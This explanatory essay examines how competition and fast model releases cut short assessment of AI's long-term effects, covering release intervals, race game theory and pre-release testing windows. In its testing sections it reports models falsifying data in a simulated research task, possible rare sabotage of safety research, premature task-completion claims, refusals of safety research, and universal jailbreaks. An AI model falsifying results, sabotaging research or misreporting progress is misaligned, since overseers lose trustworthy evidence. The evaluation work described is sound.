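# How commercial pressure and fast AI releases limit the assessment of long-term consequences

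## What assessing the long-term effects of AI involves

Assessing the long-term effects of AI means finding out how the use of AI systems changes people, organisations and society over years. The work belongs to technology assessment, a field that took shape in the United States in the 1960s as policy research into the consequences of new technologies such as supersonic aircraft. Assessments of AI usually study a product built on a model, which is a large program that a company has trained on data to write, reason or carry out tasks. The companies that train and release models are called developers. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. A downstream effect is a change that follows from a system's use, such as a shift in hiring or the loss of a skill, rather than a property of the model.

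Companies replace models much faster than anyone can study their long-term effects. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026. Seven weeks later, on 18 November, it released Gemini 4 Neon, which replaced Argon in the Gemini app, as Constantin reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026).

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors lose a skill when software does part of it for them. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The doctors worked first without AI, then with a tool that marks possible polyps on the screen, then without it again. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025, included 5,013 examinations and was published in June 2026. It covered one version of one tool and found no lasting loss of skill. A developer that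 replaced its model every seven weeks would go through about 34 models between the first examination and publication. The polyp detector is a narrow medical device, and such devices are not replaced that often, but a study of how chatbots affect the skills of lawyers or programmers would need much the same comparison before, during and after use.

### The life of a model

During training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers using large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and finish tasks. Staff can score it on standard tests along the way and catch some bad behaviour early. They can't learn anything about its effects on users at this stage because the model has no users yet.

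Employees usually get the model next. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's engineers using the two models before release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This use reveals faults that standard tests miss and gives a first impression of how the model changes the pace of work. But the engineers are experts in the technology, so their experience is a poor guide to how the model will affect schoolchildren or patients.

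Around the same time, the developer, sometimes with outside evaluators, tests the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, often in a short period. These tests show what one version does in situations that the testers thought of, and the developer can still change that version afterwards. Early testers of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and marked tasks as finished too soon. OpenAI believes that some of these reviewers missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If so, some of their reports described a version that customers never received.

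Companies often release AI models in steps. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) and released it more widely on 10 November. Anthropic instead divides access by risk. Its Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A limited release brings the first real users, along with their complaints and attempts at misuse. Common errors can show up in the thirteen days between Google's two releases, but it takes far longer to notice slower effects, such as junior staff no longer learning a skill.

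After general release, the evidence becomes much richer and downstream effects can begin to appear, but the developer keeps changing the product. At the pace of releases in late 2026, a year-long study of people who use the Gemini app would cover several successive models, and the researchers would have to work out which model caused which effects.

Companies usually retire a model some time after replacing it. OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated (still working, but with a shutdown date) or shut down. A forum post, *Clarification needed*, gives the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 19 February 2026 as the retirement date for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet dated February 2025. A model that is surpassed within weeks may therefore stay available for a year or more, which gives researchers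 some help. That would not have been enough for the Norwegian trial, which needed the same software for three and a half years. Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the models' weights, the numbers that define them, and hopes to make past models public again at some point. Until then, nobody outside the company can rerun a retired model as a baseline.

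### Three objects of assessment

Assessing a model can mean examining what it can do, how it behaves when people use it, or how its use changes society over time. Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, call these three layers capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Misinformation is one of their examples. A capability test can show how likely a model is to produce false statements. Testing whether readers believe them falls under human interaction and requires a study with readers. A fall in a country's trust in its news media would be a systemic impact, which may not exist until very many people use the system.

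Most testing before release measures capability. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which restates the framework, treats capability results as early indicators of harm but insufficient evidence of real-world harm on their own. They are also insufficient evidence of benefit, and the clearest numbers on this come from medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of doctors working with AI and found a single randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups of physicians. Someone who knew only the 92% would have predicted a large improvement that did not happen. The trial used written cases and a model from 2023. Doctors with more practice and a newer model might do better, but that would also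 have to be measured.

A second gap lies between how well people perform with a system and how using it affects them over time. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviewed, using polyp-marking software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a separate Polish study, the rate in examinations done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI had become routine. Sánchez treats the fall only as a signal, because a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes.

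Pedersen and colleagues saw no such fall in Norway, but they tested doctors after taking the tool away altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in their other examinations. The Norwegian researchers suggest that the loss may fade once the tool is gone. Both findings could be right. Even a thorough test of the software could not have produced either finding, because the change may have been in the doctors.

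A poor score on a capability test is evidence against some dangers, such as expert help with a weapon, because a model can't cause harm through an ability it lacks. But a model that performs badly can still cause harm when people rely on it more than they should. One study in Sánchez's review concerns a sepsis-warning model already used in clinical care. When outside researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

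### Why knowledge and control arrive at different times

This general problem is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called Collingridge's dilemma. Society can easily change a technology while it is young, but nobody can yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is part of how people live and work, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British Royal Commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

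Collingridge thought forecasts of this kind would keep failing. He therefore recommended choices that are easy to reverse and systems that stay flexible, so that mistakes do less damage when people discover them.

The effects of AI that become hard to reverse are mostly outside the model. A developer can alter or withdraw software in a day, but if a hospital has hired fewer trainees, or a university has dropped an exercise that students now have a chatbot do, withdrawing the model does not bring these back. How hard any particular effect is to reverse is an open question, and the Norwegian result is a small piece of evidence that some may reverse on their own once the tool is gone.

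The "pacing problem" is a related idea from law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, developed it with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert in the 2011 book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. They argue that law changes more slowly than technology and that the gap is widening. One reason they give is that many legal frameworks assume a technology will stay roughly as it was when legislators wrote the rules. The other is that legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower to adjust.

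The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma call for different remedies, though people often confuse them. Rules take years to write even when everyone knows exactly what a technology is doing, so faster lawmaking would help with the pacing problem. It would not help with Collingridge's dilemma, because even a legislature that could act overnight would have very little evidence to act on.

### Three durations

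Both problems depend on how three lengths of time compare. The release interval is the time between a developer's consecutive model releases. The evidence lag is the time from a system's release to reliable evidence about one of its downstream effects. The third is the time a government or other body needs to make or change a rule.

Release intervals are the easiest to look up. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The OpenAI dates below come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a third-party list, and leave out specialised models for images, voice and security work. The Anthropic dates come from the company's own pages, except the one for Fable 5.1, which is based on Vonk's statement in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026) that it came out two months before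 Fable 5.2.

| Developer | Releases in 2026 | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September (selected users); Carbon, 10 November; Hydrogen, 12 November; Neon, 18 November | 41 days, then 2, then 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September; GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 17 November | 27 days, then 22 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June; Fable 5.1, about September; Fable 5.2, 9 November | about three months, then two |

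The time between releases depends on which models one compares, because developers sell several sizes at once and a new small model does not replace a large one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol, a comparable model. Argon, which Google released in autumn, was the company's first proprietary model above the small "Flash" class in more than seven months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During that gap, Google released four Flash models in 106 days while its promised flagship ran late, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). As of late 2026, a leading model generally has a successor within two or three months, and sometimes within weeks.

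The other two durations run to years. In the Norwegian case, four years and seven months passed between the first examination and publication. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, with many of its duties due to apply only later.

How much this mismatch matters depends on whether evidence about one model holds for the next. It probably does when the models are similar. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison of polyp detectors from different companies that found only minor differences, so their own result may well hold for later versions than the one they tested. Neon scored just one point above Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index, a difference that would hardly make a study of Carbon's users out of date. Evidence is less likely to hold when new models change what people use them for. Keverenge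 observes that tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT Work now take on entire projects, where earlier ones answered questions. A careful three-year study of people who ask a chatbot questions might be of little use for understanding people who give it whole projects.

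## How competition shortens release schedules

A frontier model loses much of its advantage within months, so delaying its release uses up part of the period when it can earn the most. A toll bridge, by contrast, will earn about as much next year as this year, so opening it a week late does little damage. Both are paid for before the first customer arrives, but that sunk cost alone is no reason to hurry, because the owner can't recover it by changing plans.

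### The revenue period

The policy writer Dean Ball objected to US government limits on who could use new frontier models in a June 2026 essay that Willison (2026) quotes. He argued that a developer earns back a significant part of its training costs in the few months after release, while the model is still among the best, and that profit margins shrink once rivals catch up and customers have a choice.

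The rivals' schedule determines when a new model loses its lead, so a developer that releases a week late has one week less in the lead. If the model earns an extra *r* dollars a week while it leads, the developer releases it at time *t*, and rivals catch up at time *T*, the extra earnings are *r*(*T* − *t*). Each week of delay therefore costs the developer *r* dollars.

The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz used Artificial Analysis' index of model ability to estimate how long a lead lasts. He found a median gap of about three and a half months between large gains at the frontier (three points or more). An extra week of testing takes up about 7% of that time, and an extra month takes up more than a quarter. Tunguz also found that the number of models the major developers release each month had shown no upward trend since November 2025, when his data begin. This suggests that competition was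 keeping release intervals short but not shortening them further.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that customers notice which model is ahead and quickly move some of their spending to it. Its revenue grew by about 45% that quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers slow by the company's own standards. He attributes the slowdown mainly to model quality, saying that customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions problems with the data-retention rules for Fable, and other commentators blamed a seasonal dip. This is only one quarter at one company, and a company still growing this fast can survive delaying a release by a few weeks.

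### What a week of testing is worth

Suppose a developer could test a model for one more week. The delay would cost it $500 million and cut the chance of a serious harm by one percentage point. The harm would cost society $100 billion, of which the developer would pay $10 billion. With these invented numbers, a careful company would skip the extra week, because the testing would reduce its own expected losses by only $100 million. That decision would be bad for society, because the testing would have reduced total expected losses by $1 billion.

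The extra week of testing is worth 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, to the developer. Delaying would cost it $500 million, so it releases without waiting. The week is worth 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, to society, so the developer should have waited. Now suppose its rivals also wait a week. The developer loses far fewer customers, and the delay costs it only $50 million. This is less than $100 million, so the same developer, with the same view of the risk, decides to test.

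With these damages, the developer and society disagree whenever a week's delay costs between $100 million and $1 billion. Below that range the developer would test without outside pressure, and above it the test isn't worth the money even to society. It is hard to say where real companies fall. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. A $500 million loss would be almost 40% of a week's revenue. Most customers would keep paying for the old model during the extra week, so an ordinary delay probably costs less than that. A delay could cost more if a rival had just released something much better.

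The example also treats the developer's loss as society's loss, which is only roughly right. When a customer switches to a rival, the rival gains what the developer loses. But users also go without a better model for a week, which matters a great deal to some of them.

An extra week of testing would tell a developer almost nothing about slow effects, such as whether junior lawyers will stop learning to draft contracts. If it cut the chance of a $100 billion harm by only a thousandth of a percentage point, it would be worth $1 million to society, far less than the $500 million it would cost. A study long enough to answer the question would last longer than the model would earn revenue. So even a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would not find long-term effects by testing for another week, and could not afford to wait for years while its rivals kept releasing.

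One reason a developer would pay for only part of the damage is that a company can't pay out more than it owns, and insurance may not cover the rest. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry. Another reason is that victims have to show which company's product harmed them. That is feasible after a cyberattack, but it would be very hard for someone who never got a first job because many firms had cut back on trainees.

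The warning about insurance comes from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the 69,800-word risk section contains little about risks to people other than investors, and proposes that AI companies publish a second prospectus for the public. The focus on investors follows from securities law, since a prospectus exists to inform buyers of shares, but it means that the most detailed risk document a developer has to write is mostly about harm to the company and its investors.

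### Investors, data centres and states

Investors add to the pressure because they value these companies on expected growth. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that they were under pressure to keep offering slightly better models to justify those valuations. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. According to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot one quarter, stock analysts could conclude that Anthropic was slow and too cautious, even if Anthropic had good reasons to wait.

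Developers also have large costs that they must pay whether or not they release anything. According to Rijo, Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing. Mills (2026), citing the filing in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that some of its contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could also put the company in default on other agreements. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing and made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Ball argues that companies across the industry are building $100 billion data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the entire world, so a rule that limits a new model to a hundred customers undermines the investment.

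Anthropic says in the filing that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

Anthropic has some protection from its shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance their financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. A trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint a majority of the board. Outside investors therefore can't simply vote for faster releases. The company also has plenty of cash, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion. But investors can sell their shares,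 and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would pay less for them because of the public benefit status. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock.

Rivalry between states shortens release schedules mainly by discouraging governments from slowing developers down. A government could make every developer wait, so that each would lose less by waiting, as in the example above. But it has a reason not to if it thinks a foreign rival would use the time to get ahead. In September 2026, President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and added that he would not slow AI down.

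### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used game theory to model how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less able team can win by taking fewer of them.

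The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the two outcomes differ only if the AI works, and then they differ by *e*. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. The cost is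 an extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

*s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

More teams and more enmity between them reduce safety. A larger μ, which means that ability matters more in deciding who wins the race, increases safety because teams gain less by skipping precautions.

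The risks teams take also depend on what they know about each other's abilities. If each team knows only its own ability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level rises with its lead over the second team. With a lead of Δ, it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes large risks when a rival is close behind.

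The table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when μ is 2, which means that the largest possible difference in ability counts for twice as much as the whole range of safety.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
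| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The effect of information surprised the researchers most. Two bitter rivals who know neither team's ability choose complete safety here, but they run a 42% risk of disaster once they can see each other's ability. Ignorance is always the safest of the three conditions in the model, though full information can be safer than partial information when both μ and *e* are low. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot, more teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. With μ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

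Some of this fits AI releases well. There are several developers, rivals can use the time a developer spends on testing, and companies care who wins. Independent testers publish scores soon after each release, so developers have a good idea of who is ahead. This is close to the situation in the riskiest column of the table, although developers know less about their rivals' unreleased models.

Other assumptions of the model fit the AI industry badly. It assumes a single race with one winner, but developers compete again every few weeks, and the loser of one round still has customers and another chance. This lowers the stakes of each release and lets companies respond to what the others did last time. The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can do harm, although the second- and third-best systems have many users too. Safety work is purely a disadvantage in the model, but some of it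 makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Finally, the model's disaster happens all at once, so it leaves out effects that build up over years.

The race model also has no gap between a team's own losses and society's, because a team that causes a disaster loses everything it had hoped to gain. Teams still cut corners, purely because they want to win. In the example of the extra week, the developer released early partly because other people would bear most of the harm. Making developers pay for all the damage they cause would remove that incentive, but not the incentive to win.

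### What happens inside companies

Two publications from 2026 offer some evidence of how companies behave, which neither the example nor the race model shows. One draws on a large panel of experts and the other on public documents about four companies.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts rated its severity over the next five years at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that such a race would cause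 a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if organisations carried on as usual.

When the researchers asked the experts to assume practical, affordable precautions, that estimate fell to about 7%. That is a larger proportional drop than for dangerous capabilities or for weapons and cyberattacks, which both fell from about 21% to 12%. The panel may believe competition is one of the easier problems to reduce. But the survey described the precautions in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

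The study is good evidence of what well-informed people fear, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Its percentages are opinions about events that have not happened, and nobody on the panel measured whether competition had shortened a test. Experts rated the severity of risks only in their own field, and people who study competitive dynamics may worry about them more than others do. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

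For most risks, the panel also judged users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable, and developers somewhat less so. It assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to developers of general-purpose models, governments and regulators. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down bears the losses itself, while the benefits go to society at large.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, studied what happens to ethics and safety teams when their employers are rushing. He uses "ethics suppression" for cases where a company has a formal review process that no longer has much influence on decisions. This differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show. Frimpong read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. For each company, he noted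 what ethics structures existed, how much authority they had, how strong the competition was, whether staff could get concerns acted on, and what the outcome was.

All four companies had visible principles and review bodies, but Frimpong concludes that these were mostly advisory and could rarely change an important decision. At Google, he cites the dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the reorganisation of its ethics teams. At OpenAI, he cites the departure of prominent safety researchers and the 2023 leadership crisis. He says Meta's oversight tended to react to problems after a release. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft, which had the most developed review system, but argues that it faced the same pressures.

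This is weak evidence that competition caused the loss of influence. Frimpong picked companies that already had documented controversies and did not compare them with any company that had avoided controversy or faced little competition. He acknowledges that he worked alone from public sources and interviewed nobody. Google dismissed Gebru in 2020 and Mitchell in early 2021, well before ChatGPT set off the current race, so other causes must have mattered there. And if a company without much visible conflict still counts as support for the theory, it is unclear what would count against it. The study plausibly explains how a review can lose its force without anyone abolishing it. Testing that explanation would require internal records of which releases reviewers tried to delay and how often they succeeded.

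The few available accounts from staff agree with the general picture. The State of AI reports that Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that employees at AI companies keep asking one another whether they should stop, though someone who left a company over safety is more likely than most to give such an account.

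### Reasons to wait

Developers also have commercial reasons to be careful. Banks, hospitals and law firms check a supplier's governance before they buy. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a page for investors, credits Anthropic's legal status, its trust and its published safety research with making it the default choice in these industries. An investment firm has reason to describe a company's strengths generously, and the same page puts Claude's coding ability first. Still, a developer that sells mainly to businesses has more to lose from an unreliable release than one whose users pay nothing. Business customers look for security, privacy and reliability, but they have less reason to ask how a model will affect people outside the firm.

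Liability gives developers a second reason to test before release. If a court can make a company pay for more of the harm it causes, the company's own losses move closer to the total damage to society. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to pay $60 billion of the $100 billion in damage would value the extra week of testing at $600 million and would test even while its rivals went ahead. Mills reports that people who expect AI to be developed safely, including President Trump, point to civil or criminal liability as a safeguard. Liability works best for sudden harms with an obvious source.

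A reputation for caution can help or hurt an AI company's business. The State of AI observes that Anthropic's warnings about AI have helped to set it apart from its competitors. But in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The S-1 warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

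Anthropic's leaders have long argued for a "race to the top", in which a developer that takes safety seriously and still succeeds puts pressure on others to copy it. The argument is partly convincing, because companies do copy practices that customers and new recruits like. But the strategy only works if customers can tell which model is safer, and they can't see slow effects. The careful developer must also stay competitive, since rivals have little reason to imitate a company that is falling behind. The strategy therefore gives a safety-minded developer a reason to release quickly. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will not slow down on its own under "Pacing the Frontier", a proposal to slow frontier development, and wants the whole industry to move together.

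Some releases have nonetheless come late. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the research centre GovAI found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU as a web app 71 days after its US release, at a time when it was the highest-ranked model in the world. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and about 15% in the UK. Delays became less common over time, and GovAI suggests this may be partly because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to these services. If so, companies had been holding some releases back for fear of breaking the law, and that fear can matter more to a company than ten weeks of consumer revenue from a leading model.

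Anthropic lost less from the Claude delay than it may seem, because software developers in the EU could buy access to the model from the first day. There is also no sign that the company used the 71 days for more testing, and people in the United States were already using the web app. GovAI also suggests that delays declined because the companies had grown from research organisations into commercial ones, with experienced legal departments and a stronger incentive to sell everywhere.

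## How much testing fits before a release

In most published cases since late 2024, external evaluators have had a testing window of between three days and three weeks before a frontier model's release. These evaluators include two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers also test their own models, but they have a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and guard against blind spots.

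### Published testing windows

Published testing periods can refer to access time, which runs from the day an evaluator can first use the model, or working time, which covers only the days it spends testing. On 10 July 2025, four weeks before GPT-5's release, METR received its first checkpoint of the model (a saved version that may still change). It tested for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release.

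Most rows in the table below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen that quotes evaluators' reports and system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a model. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The rows for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra come from Anthropic's system card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last row comes from Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), and the GPT-4 figure comes from press reports.

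| Model | Release | Evaluator | Window | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside testers | Up to 6 months | Time allowed for testing |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Over 100 outside testers | About 10 weeks | Whole programme up to launch |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access |
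| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Work, according to OpenAI and METR respectively |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | First access to release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Work |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Work |
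| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Work |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo | 12 days | First access to release; the real window was shorter |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Work on biological risks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Whole testing period |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AISI | None | No access before release |

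The two figures for o3 and o4-mini may describe the same period, since 15 working days make three weeks.

Testing windows have become much shorter since GPT-4, but they have not shrunk steadily. METR had six days to test o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks to test GPT-5 a year later. The UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6 and no time with Mythos 5.1. Each evaluator runs its own kind of test, so the difference between METR's three weeks and Apollo's three days does not show that OpenAI cut testing time sevenfold.

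The table may also be unrepresentative. As miclchen points out, many models had outside testing of unknown length, which could be longer or shorter than the periods listed. Google's only entry is "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. The model in the last row did have testing outside Anthropic. METR tested the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings on automated AI research agreed with its own.

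### OpenAI's move from months to days

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 (*OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). According to Windows Central, one person said testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

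OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI answered that the two were nearly identical, The Decoder reports.

The published testing periods partly support the newspaper's description of testing that lasted "days". METR had only seven days with GPT-4.5, two months before the article appeared, but about three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in the same month as the article. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the launch.

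The most worrying detail is that GPT-4's testers reportedly took two months to find its dangerous capabilities, which a one-week test would have missed. It is hard to know how far this applies to newer models, because GPT-4 was an unfamiliar kind of system and testers now have ready-made tests for many of the same dangers. The claim also comes from one unnamed person, and the capabilities that took so long to find aren't named in the available accounts.

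A similar dispute concerns GPT-4o. Press reports in 2024 said that OpenAI had squeezed the model's final safety tests into about a week. Windows Central reported that the company sent out launch party invitations before the safety team had run its tests, and quoted a source as saying, "We basically failed at the process." But OpenAI's system card describes nearly four months of outside testing, from early March to late June 2024, by more than 100 people who together spoke 45 languages.

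Both accounts can be true because they describe different work. The outside testers explored several snapshots of the model, at different stages of training and with different safeguards. The safety team's final tests had to show whether the nearly finished model was safe to launch, so they could not start until that model existed. About ten weeks of the outside programme came before the launch on 13 May, and about six came after it. The programme's dates also don't show how long any one person spent testing. A developer can therefore truthfully report months of testing even if the released version had only a week of final checks.

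### What fits into a day, a week and a month

Short tests are much better at showing that a model has a problem than at showing that it has none. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that experts at the UK institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method of getting around its safeguards that works for many kinds of request. If they had found none in that time, they might still have found one in the next six hours.

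A few days are enough to run tests that already exist. In three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, the UK institute tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and compared it with two earlier models. It found no sabotage, and Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for the earlier models. The institute warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that a model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would notice.

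Detecting rare behaviour requires many runs. If a model does something in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Apollo gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times and found that the model falsified data in 17 runs, or 0.17%. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing even one case. A hundred runs were plenty to detect the behaviour in the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified data in 36 of them. Apollo could do so many runs in a three-day window because OpenAI gave it high-throughput access for two of the days.

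*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what evaluators can do in shorter and longer testing periods. With one to three weeks, they can use public benchmarks, basic prompting and standard attacks, and they often find only the obvious weaknesses. They usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. With 20 business days or more, they can build tests for the model, fix errors in those tests and repeat the runs until the results are statistically reliable.

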